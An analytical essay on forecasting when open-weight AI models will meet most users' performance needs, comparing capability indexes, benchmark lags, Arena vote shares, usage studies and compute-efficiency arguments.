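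Users' needs can go on the same scale. A firm could collect a few hundred of its own tasks, run several models with known scores on them, and estimate the tasks' difficulty (D) and slope (α). If it needs 95% of the tasks done correctly, it needs a model with a capability of D + ln(0.95/0.05)/α, or D + 2.94/α. If its tasks behaved like ARC-AGI, that would be about 159. If they behaved like WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, it would be about 182. GPT-5 is at 150, so the firm would have a far longer wait in the second case, even though GPT-5 would already complete more than half of the tasks in both.

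### One ability or many

The formula assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and ask how much it matters. The formula's predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in a different kind of measurement, the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

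Encouragingly for forecasters, the best models' capabilities also rose in a roughly straight line, even though the calculation used no release dates. They rose by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But when Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, it bent in April 2024, and capabilities rose almost twice as fast afterward.

The exceptions form a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In a related analysis that Ho and colleagues describe, Greg Burnham found that two numbers accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly general capability,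 and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

Suppose such a model scores 59% on WeirdML, as a model at 150 should, but only 25% on ARC-AGI, as a model at 140 should. If we keep the two benchmarks' parameters fixed, the capability that best fits both results is about 142. A model at 142 should score 43% on WeirdML and 33% on ARC-AGI, so the index would seriously underrate this model for the kind of work WeirdML tests and somewhat overrate it for the kind ARC-AGI tests.

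Another reason for the good overall fit is that the models range widely in capability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the original scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so almost any sensible test will rank them correctly. But the ten best models were all within about 0.2 of one another. Forecasters who compare open and closed frontiers work within a similarly narrow range, where a special strength in coding can easily outweigh a difference in general capability.

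Other researchers score abilities separately. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A rating of 0 means a question doesn't require the ability, and 5 means it requires a very high level of it, such as graduate education for most kinds of knowledge. A model with a score of 4 on one scale should correctly answer about half of the questions rated 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. Unlike scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's ADeLe scores don't change when other models join the comparison.

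The post combined the 18 scales into 10 groups and plotted the scores of 21 models by release date. The best scores rose in all 10 groups, almost always in a straight line. This is good evidence that no ability is stuck, at least in text, but it doesn't show that abilities rise at the same speed, which matters for predicting a crossing date. The analysis also included no agent tasks, no questions above level 5 and no Claude models, so it omits much of what separated the leading models in 2026.

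### How the lag changes with the test

If capability really had only one dimension, open-weight models would trail closed ones by about the same time on every test. They don't.

Benchmarks differ in whether they are public or private. Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so developers can train on them, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text from the internet. The organisers of a private benchmark keep the questions or the answers secret. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The analysts measured the lag on each benchmark as the time from when a closed model first passed a score such as 40% to when an open model did.

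Training for the public tests probably explains part of the difference, but other factors may have widened it. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the effect of the type of task is hard to separate from the effect of keeping the questions secret. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform worse than it should. OpenAI also had access to some questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped closed models reach its score thresholds early.

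CAISI found a similar contrast in software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Odds give a fairer comparison than percentages when one test is harder than the other. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about 5 times on the private one. However, translating a whole program is a bigger job than fixing one fault, so the wider gap on the private test may reflect GLM-5.2's weakness at long tasks as well as the effect of training for the public test.

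How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the type of work. AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and with longer attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and in the 32-step attack it fell below a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan.

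Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a separate index for hacking that Epoch built from about fifteen benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index, on which GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task that models could complete and put open models about 5.7 months behind, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Epoch AI also tested a quite different skill, using 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

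| Measured by | Type of test | Open-weight lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 |
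| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |

The tests don't account for all of the variation, because the rows also differ in date, in the open-weight models tested and in how the analysts counted months. The results conflict on whether open models are relatively weak at hacking. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking than for general capability, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. Timing may explain the difference. According to AISI, two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. An open model released in June could be four months behind by matching February's closed models, which came before those jumps. By October, an open model that still hadn't matched the jumps would be at least six months behind.

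The choice of test still changes a forecast considerably. If the lag used is ten months instead of four, the predicted date when open-weight models reach the performance mainstream users demand is half a year later.

### The October 2026 revision

When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5 on October 27, 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on the new version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot AI had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that anyone could download that day scored 32, less than Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model.

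The new version has nine tests. Those with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight. That share was 45% in version 4.3 and 40% before that, according to an Artificial Analysis post that The Code reproduced. Tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, also carry at least 60%. Two of the tests are new. In FrontierCode 2.0, agents change real open-source programs, and the changes must be good enough for the programs' maintainers to accept. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the agent carries out 70 scientific research tasks by typing commands.

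The results only partly support private questions as the explanation for the wider gap. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allow a rough breakdown of the 12 points between the two models. For FrontierCode, the table uses 28%, the best score of any open-weight model, as the upper limit for Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
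|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt (research physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

More than half of the gap comes from two public tests that carry a quarter of the weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 67%, the highest of any model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of general computer work. Much of the widening therefore seems to come from testing different and harder tasks. Secrecy may still matter, since open-weight developers had little time to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science, even though its questions are public.

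Harder tests can widen a score gap without any change in the models. If an open-weight model has a capability of 150, a closed one has 158, and a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 130, the formula predicts scores of 88% and 94%, a gap of 6 points. At a difficulty of 154, it predicts 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. A jump from 3 points to 12 after a revision may therefore mean that the old tests had become too easy to show the full difference, and open models need not have fallen four times as far behind.

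### Two indexes from one company

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on the same day. It is an item response estimate, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on the nine tests. The leading closed and open-weight models had the following scores on the two indexes in late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and HeadTopics.

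| Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 65 | 46 | 19 |
| Progress Index, version 1 | 368 | 337 | 31 |

The two differences can't be compared directly because the first is in points out of 100 and the second is on a scale with no natural zero. Without a natural zero, we also can't conclude that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 92% of its rival's capability. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured on this index is easier to interpret.

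The Progress Index is better for forecasting dates because a threshold set on it this year should still mean roughly the same thing next year. A revision of the Intelligence Index removes most of the history that a trend line needs. Six days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the 110 models that Raschka covers in *AA Intelligence Index* had a version 5 score.

An advantage of the Intelligence Index is that anyone can break it down into its component scores. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with 26 overall, 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general questions, 19 for coding and 13 for science. A firm that wanted help with reports would underestimate this model from its overall score alone, and a laboratory that wanted help with science would overestimate it.

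Even a model's total score varies with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, which cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost $0.98. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so whether it trails Opus 5.5 depends on how much the user is willing to spend. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't necessarily the best choice on a small budget, though, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 per task.

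### A separate crossing for each ability

A forecaster can also track each ability separately instead of using a single scale. An open-weight model becomes good enough when every ability the user needs reaches the required level, so the date to forecast is when the last ability does so.

A hypothetical law firm needs a model to read long contracts and avoid inventing facts. The firm needs a score of 70 on a test of reading contracts, where the best open-weight model scores 65 and gains 10 points a year. It needs 90 on a test of factual reliability, where the model scores 60 and gains 12 points a year. If the firm's needs stay the same, the model will read contracts well enough in six months but won't be reliable enough for two and a half years. Averaging the two tests would give a need of 80, a current score of 62.5 and a gain of 11 points a year, so the model would reach the required average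 after about 19 months. By then, it would score only 79 for reliability, and the firm would still reject it.

The average is misleading because a surplus of one ability offsets a shortage of another. In a similar example from the ADeLe post, a question needs level 4 in mathematics and related fields and level 3 in the natural sciences, and the model is at level 6 in the first and level 1 in the second. The model will probably fail for lack of one scientific fact, however good its mathematics is.

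Some of the tests in the Intelligence Index already apply this rule to individual tasks. In FrontierCode, a change that fails any essential check scores zero. AutomationBench-AA, which covers office software, gives zero for a task if the model breaks a rule it was supposed to respect. GDP.pdf, a test of working from long professional documents, sets about 13 criteria per task and counts only attempts that meet them all. The best model did so in 33% of attempts. If it met each criterion independently, it must have met about 92% of them. It could have met fewer if its failures were concentrated in a few bad attempts. The index then averages the nine tests, so a model can still offset a weak result on one test with strong results on others. Avoiding invented answers counts for only 5% of the total, although it would determine whether the law firm could use the model.

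The slowest-ability rule is biased towards late dates, because adding an ability to the list can delay the predicted crossing but never bring it forward. Uncertainty about each ability also pushes the date later. If each of five independent abilities has an even chance of being good enough by the end of 2027, the chance that all five will be good enough by then is about 3%. Abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be higher, but a list of cautious requirements can still make almost any forecast pessimistic.

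Users can also work around a weak ability. The law firm could have a junior lawyer check every citation, or give the model a search tool, and the firm would then need less than 90 for reliability. The forecaster should therefore list only abilities that the user can't replace at a reasonable cost.

### Weights from users' choices

The other alternative is to keep a single number but let users decide what goes into it. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions 25% each, but nobody claims that users value them equally. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who use their method could give more weight to the benchmarks most relevant to their own work.

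The gap between two models depends heavily on how much weight a user gives each kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench-Science but no higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap is therefore 25 points for someone who does only scientific research, but at most 2.5 points for someone whose work is 90% general computer tasks and 10% research. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be good enough for the second user.

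Few people could say what weight they put on each ability, but an analyst can estimate the weights from what they choose. In the simplest version, the value of a model to a user is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − λ × price

where x₁ and x₂ are the model's scores for two abilities, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on them, and λ is how much the user dislikes paying. The chance that the user picks model A over model B is 1/(1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))), which has the same shape as the formula for benchmark scores. The analyst collects many real choices, or votes on pairs of answers, and finds the weights that predict them best. Suppose that, at equal prices, users are as likely to be won over by 5 extra points for coding as by 10 extra points for writing. A point for coding is then worth two for writing.

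This ties the vertical axis to something users do, but the estimates can easily mislead. People choose models out of habit, or because their employer has a contract, and a simple formula will treat those choices as a preference for whatever the popular model is good at. Abilities also tend to rise together, and if every model that is better at coding is also better at writing, we can't tell from users' choices which improvement they wanted. Models with uneven abilities, such as those that score high on Burnham's "Claudiness", are the most informative, although a single index describes them worst.

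A weighted sum also brings back the law firm's problem, because enough skill at reading contracts could outweigh any number of invented facts. Adner and Levinthal's functional threshold suggests a way to combine the two alternatives. The forecaster first sets a minimum for each ability the user can't do without, then uses the weights only to compare models that meet every minimum. The open-weight crossing comes on the first date when a single model meets all the minimums and has a weighted score high enough for the user. Two models, one that codes well enough and another that is reliable enough, don't meet this test together unless the user is willing to divide the work between them.

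## What performance users need and how it can be observed

In 1985 Seagate's customers could tell its engineers that they wanted 40 or 60 MB of storage, but chatbot users can't say that they need 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster has to infer performance demanded from what users ask for, which answers they accept, which model they choose and what they pay.

### Why users can't state a requirement

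Many requests have no agreed test of success. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its categories with requests such as making an email more formal and explaining what to look for in a health plan. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether the new email is formal enough. The health-plan answer could omit the most important cost and still read well, and the user might not notice until the bill arrived. People who overlook errors overestimate how well a model serves them, so asking them whether it is good enough tends to underestimate the performance they need.

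People also find out what they need by using the product. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, grouped ChatGPT's users by sign-up date and found that messages per active user had grown in every group. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". A survey of those users at sign-up would have missed the needs they discovered later.

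Even when a task is well defined, the accuracy it requires depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer saves a firm v dollars and an error that nobody notices costs it L dollars. A model that is right with probability p is worth using if pv is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (v + L)

If a correct answer saves a firm $5 and an error costs it $95, the model has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth using. If an employee can catch every error by spending $1 worth of time on each answer, the model has to be right only more than 20% of the time for the same task, because at 20% the average saving per answer equals the $1 cost of checking.

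Users also have minimum requirements for speed and privacy, which a capability index doesn't measure. A voice assistant that takes ten seconds to answer is too slow for conversation, even if the answer is excellent. Privacy rules can exclude a closed model run by its developer, no matter how high it scores.

### What people ask for

Usage records show what people use chatbots for in everyday life. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher had to read them. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgments on a public set of conversations.

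Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, made up about 29% of messages. By July 2025, writing and seeking information each made up 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the whole period, and mathematical calculation 3%.

Topics are a poor guide to difficulty, so some of the work on this list may be harder than it looks. Practical guidance includes both party ideas and health questions, and a request to edit text may involve a birthday card or a contract.

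The people with the hardest work may also be leaving the sample. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have been moving to coding tools and agents outside ChatGPT. The number of technical requests still roughly doubled, because total messages grew more than fivefold. The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out firms with business accounts. In a study of Claude that they cite, programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. Technical help made up 37% of work-related ChatGPT messages from people in computing jobs, 16% from engineers and scientists, and about 8% from everyone else.

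The study also measured satisfaction roughly, by having another language model read the user's next message and rate the exchange as good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Even then, up to a fifth of the exchanges that could be rated good or bad were bad, yet people kept coming back, so they evidently didn't require a perfect model. The ratio of good to bad was lowest for images and other media, at 1.7, and for technical help, at 2.7. These figures probably overstate satisfaction with ChatGPT, because users who give up without replying leave no next message, and users who don't notice an error look satisfied.

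### Running real requests through smaller models

Coverage tests measure difficulty more directly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 71.3% for the best local model. That figure combines four question sets, and only the first consists of questions people typed into a chatbot.

| Set | Type of question | Number | Best single local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real chats | 500,000 | 88.9% |
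| NaturalReasoning | Reasoning problems | 500,000 | 64.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad exam | 12,000 | 80.4% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level exam | 26,500 | 51.5% |

The simple average of the four results is 71.4%, so the headline figure apparently gives 12,000 exam questions as much weight as half a million chats. Weighting by the number of questions would raise it to about 76%, and counting only the chats, to 89%. The coverage of "real-world queries" can therefore vary by almost 18 percentage points for the same models.

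Combining this test with the usage records gives a rough estimate of the share of ChatGPT consumers' messages in July 2025 that a local model could handle. The estimate assumes that the model handles technical requests as well as it handles the reasoning problems, fails at every request involving images or other media, and handles everything else as well as it handles the chats. With 5% technical requests and 7% media requests, it would cover about 81% of messages. The media requests lower the total by about six points and the technical ones by about one, which suggests, despite the crude assumptions, that a missing feature can matter more than a difference in reasoning.

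Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models together could handle 88.7% of requests. This assumes a perfect router, which sends each request to whichever of more than 20 models gets it right. Having that many attempts raises the figure even if every answer is a guess. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so if 20 models answered at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing, but some of the 88.7% is probably luck of this kind, which no real router could exploit.

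The chats have no official answers, so the researchers had a language model compare each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. The 89% is how often a small open model's answer was judged at least as good as the larger model's, which may differ from how often users would have been satisfied. A small model's answer counts as a success even if both answers are equally bad, and as a failure if it is adequate but the larger model's is better.

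In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At 89% coverage, about three of those 26 answers would be worse than the bigger model's. A user might notice none of them, or only the one that mattered. The main test used single questions, so it doesn't measure how often a small model loses track of earlier messages in a long conversation.

A firm could avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own requests. Its staff would judge whether each answer was good enough to use, without knowing which model wrote it. They would still fail to recognise some errors, but the result would no longer depend on how good a rival model was.

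### What people can tell apart

Arena, the voting site formerly called LM Arena, hides the two models' names until the user has voted and ignores any votes cast later, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players. If model A is rated R_A and model B is rated R_B, A's expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

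A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64% of the votes, as Tunguz (2026) notes.

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) rated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading closed model for everyday chat, at 1,527. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports the same rating for the week of November 23 to 29, and 1,488 for Kimi K3, the highest-rated open-weight model. A 39-point lead gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected share of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of head-to-head votes against Kimi K3. With margins of error of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 for Kimi K3, the share is between about 54% and 57%.

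This share includes ties, which the site's original method counted as half a win for each model, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Arena also publishes a ranking without ties. In that ranking, the entries that match the two models by price and licence are rated 1,550 and 1,501. The 49-point gap means the closed model should win about 57% of decided votes. The two results are consistent if about a fifth of votes are ties. In 100 comparisons, the closed model would then win 46, Kimi K3 would win 34 and 20 would be ties, so voters would prefer the closed model less than half the time.

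Tied votes between models are useful evidence about demand. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* describes a 1967 method that treats a tie as a difference too small for the voter to act on. If the models have strengths π_A and π_B, the chance that A wins outright is π_A/(π_A + νπ_B). The number ν is 1 if there are no ties, and it rises as voters need a larger difference to choose a winner. When ν is 1.5, two equally strong models tie in 20% of votes. An analyst could estimate ν separately for students, lawyers and programmers to see which of them still notice improvements.

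The same 56% can result from very different experiences, which an overall rating can't distinguish. The closed model might be clearly better for 11% of requests, while votes on the other 89% are random. A user could then switch to Kimi K3 and lose nothing on about nine requests in ten. Or the closed model might be clearly better for 56% of requests and clearly worse for 44%. A user would then do best to keep both.

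Arena's votes also don't show whether either answer was good enough, since a tie may mean that both were excellent or both were useless. One way to judge this is to compare newer models with an older one that satisfied people. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most of the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, when most of the readable reactions were favourable. Arena now ranks the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st, well below open-weight models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If those users' standards haven't risen since, open-weight models now exceed them for everyday chat.

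Arena voters can judge only what they see, and they also reward things that have little to do with capability. When Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Llama 3.1 405B rose. Voters are also volunteers who can vote as often as they like, so the ratings give extra weight to the requests of enthusiasts.

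The kind of request changes the result even more. ITHome and Arena report Kimi K3.1 Pro's place in rankings for several kinds of work. The vote shares implied by the ratings can be compared across these rankings, but the ratings themselves can't.

| Kind of request | Leading closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap | Closed model's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 1,483 | 44 | 56% |
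| Chat about software and IT | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,549 | 1,528 | 21 | 53% |
| Building web pages | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,822 | 1,683 | 139 | 69% |

The gap is smallest for chat about software and largest for building web pages, although both involve programming. This is probably because a voter can open a finished web page and see whether it works, but may only skim code in a chat. If so, the 53% partly measures how hard the answers are to check. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) likewise warns that preference margins in chat may not carry over to mathematical reasoning or specialised technical work.

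People may fail to notice large differences in capability when the task is easy. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), about 20 people had short social conversations with a robot that ran on models with 4, 8 or 30 billion parameters, and they showed no clear preference for the largest. Participants who used AI more frequently tended to rank the largest model's intelligence higher, so experience may make people more demanding, although the sample is too small to rely on. Arena, which has far more votes, shows a similar case in everyday chat, where Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1,502 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1,503.

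A single rating also poorly predicts votes between similar models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. Two versions give nearly the same answer, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. This matters little when comparing Gemini 4 Carbon with Kimi K3, which come from different companies, but someone deciding whether a new version of their current model is an improvement should compare the two versions directly.

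Such a test needs more votes than most firms would expect. A firm would need about 600 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 56 to 44. With 100, it would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that there was no difference at all.

### What extra performance is worth

A vote costs nothing, so it can't show how much people would give up for the better answer. Choice experiments add a price, usually by offering people different sums to go without a service for a while and recording how many accept each sum. Chatterji and colleagues cite experiments by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who estimated that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it.

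That estimate compares having AI with not having it, so it doesn't show what level of performance users need. Someone who would want $100 to go without any chatbot for a month might accept $1 to swap the best one for the second best. To measure how much people value extra performance, researchers would have to let them try two models blind and then choose between them at different prices.

Suppose they did this with Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3, and 56% chose the closed model at equal prices, as on Arena. The rest of this example is invented. If each extra dollar a month lowered the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the closed model by 0.1, its share would fall to 50% at about $2.25 extra and to 32% at $10 extra. The extra performance would then be worth about $2.25 a month to the median participant. This estimate could still be wrong for real purchases, because people spend imaginary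 money more freely and a short trial may not include the one request a year that justifies the subscription.

Actual spending shows what users value without relying on imaginary money. ITHome lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, although Fable 5.2 is rated 25 points lower for everyday chat. Customers who pay this much presumably value something that chat votes don't capture. The same rankings suggest that this is its ability to build web pages and work as an agent. Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 53 points for building web pages, and on Arena's ranking of agents its "net improvement" is 27%, against 16% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

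Spending is hard to interpret for other reasons. An employer may pay for a model that its staff didn't choose. If a subscription costs $20 a month, someone who would pay $15 for a better model stays on the free plan and spends nothing, as does someone who would pay nothing for it. Closed models also aren't always more expensive than open-weight ones. ITHome lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at $3 and $15, and the closed Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10, so a customer who picks Gemini may be doing so to save money.

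### Three meanings of "most"

Even a forecaster who knew every user's threshold would have to decide what "good enough for most" means. It could mean the median user, the median request or the median dollar. The following example uses invented figures to show how much these can differ. For simplicity, it assumes that all of a person's requests need the same score.

| Group | People | Requests per person each week | Spending per person each month | Score needed |
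|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 60 | 5 | $1 | 30 |
| Office workers | 30 | 40 | $20 | 50 |
| Programmers | 10 | 100 | $200 | 70 |

Casual users are the majority, so the median user needs a score of 30. But they send only 300 of the 2,500 weekly requests, while the office workers send 1,200, so the median request needs a score of 50. The ten programmers spend $2,000 of the monthly total of $2,660, so the median dollar comes from someone who needs a score of 70. If the best open-weight score is 45 and rises 10 points a year while needs stay the same, open-weight models are already good enough for the median user, and will be good enough for the median request in six months and for the median dollar in two and a half years.

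Each data source tends to fit one of these meanings. Usage records and votes usually measure requests, because they count every message or vote once, so heavy users carry the most weight. Among adults who told OpenAI their age, those under 26 sent 46% of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues also drew a sample with no more than six messages from each user, to get closer to the typical person. Sales figures measure dollars, which is the measure that matters to an investor in OpenAI or Anthropic. A government that wants to know whether most citizens could manage with open-weight models needs figures for people.

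Usage and spending can diverge in real markets as they do in the invented one. On Vercel in August 2026, open models handled most of the text, but Anthropic received most of the money.

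## Whether open-weight releases will keep pace

Adding four months to the date of a closed release gives a good forecast only while the causes of that lag persist. The lag is surprisingly short because most open-weight developers have little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Such developers have stayed close because training keeps getting cheaper, because they can copy the leaders' methods and, by many accounts, because they train on the leaders' outputs. The forecast also depends on them continuing to publish their weights.

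### Cheaper training and the "meek models" argument

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to better chips and to algorithms that need fewer calculations.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this trend will eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 at a time. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute, the number of calculations adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a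 year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the frontier one.

More effective compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the rest. If both developers start with the 10²⁰ calculations that $1,000 buys in this model, the formula gives these results:

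| Years | Meek developer's loss | Frontier developer's loss | Difference | Meek developer's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | 9.6 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. But the lag, which Gundlach and colleagues don't calculate, grows by almost six months every year. After 20 years, the meek developer has only as much effective compute as the frontier developer had after about ten, yet the two models predict text almost equally well. The lag alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether cheap models are keeping pace, because it continues to grow even as their users stop noticing any difference.

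Leading open-weight developers keep raising their budgets, so they are not meek in this sense. Suppose one always spends a tenth as much as the leader. At 14-fold growth a year, it reaches the leader's present level after ln(10)/ln(14) years, or about ten and a half months, and the lag stays constant. This lag is well over the four months Epoch AI measured in early 2026, so either something besides cheaper training is helping or these growth rates, which come mostly from data up to 2022, are out of date.

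Another weakness of the model is that it assumes all developers learn from the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models that generate their own training data. Their data are also mixed. On the MMLU-Pro exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged with the best models at any price. But when they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

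In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers narrow the claim. They prove that the performance gap between rich and poor developers eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

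One of their examples is the length of task a model can complete. A model that fails each step with probability ε has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps for a frontier model that fails 1% of the time and 34 for a follower that fails 2% of the time. If the failure rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.4%, the gap between them shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.3, but the task lengths grow to 693 and 173 steps. The choice of model would then matter little to a programmer who checks the code after every step, but it would matter more than before to one who wants to hand over a whole project.

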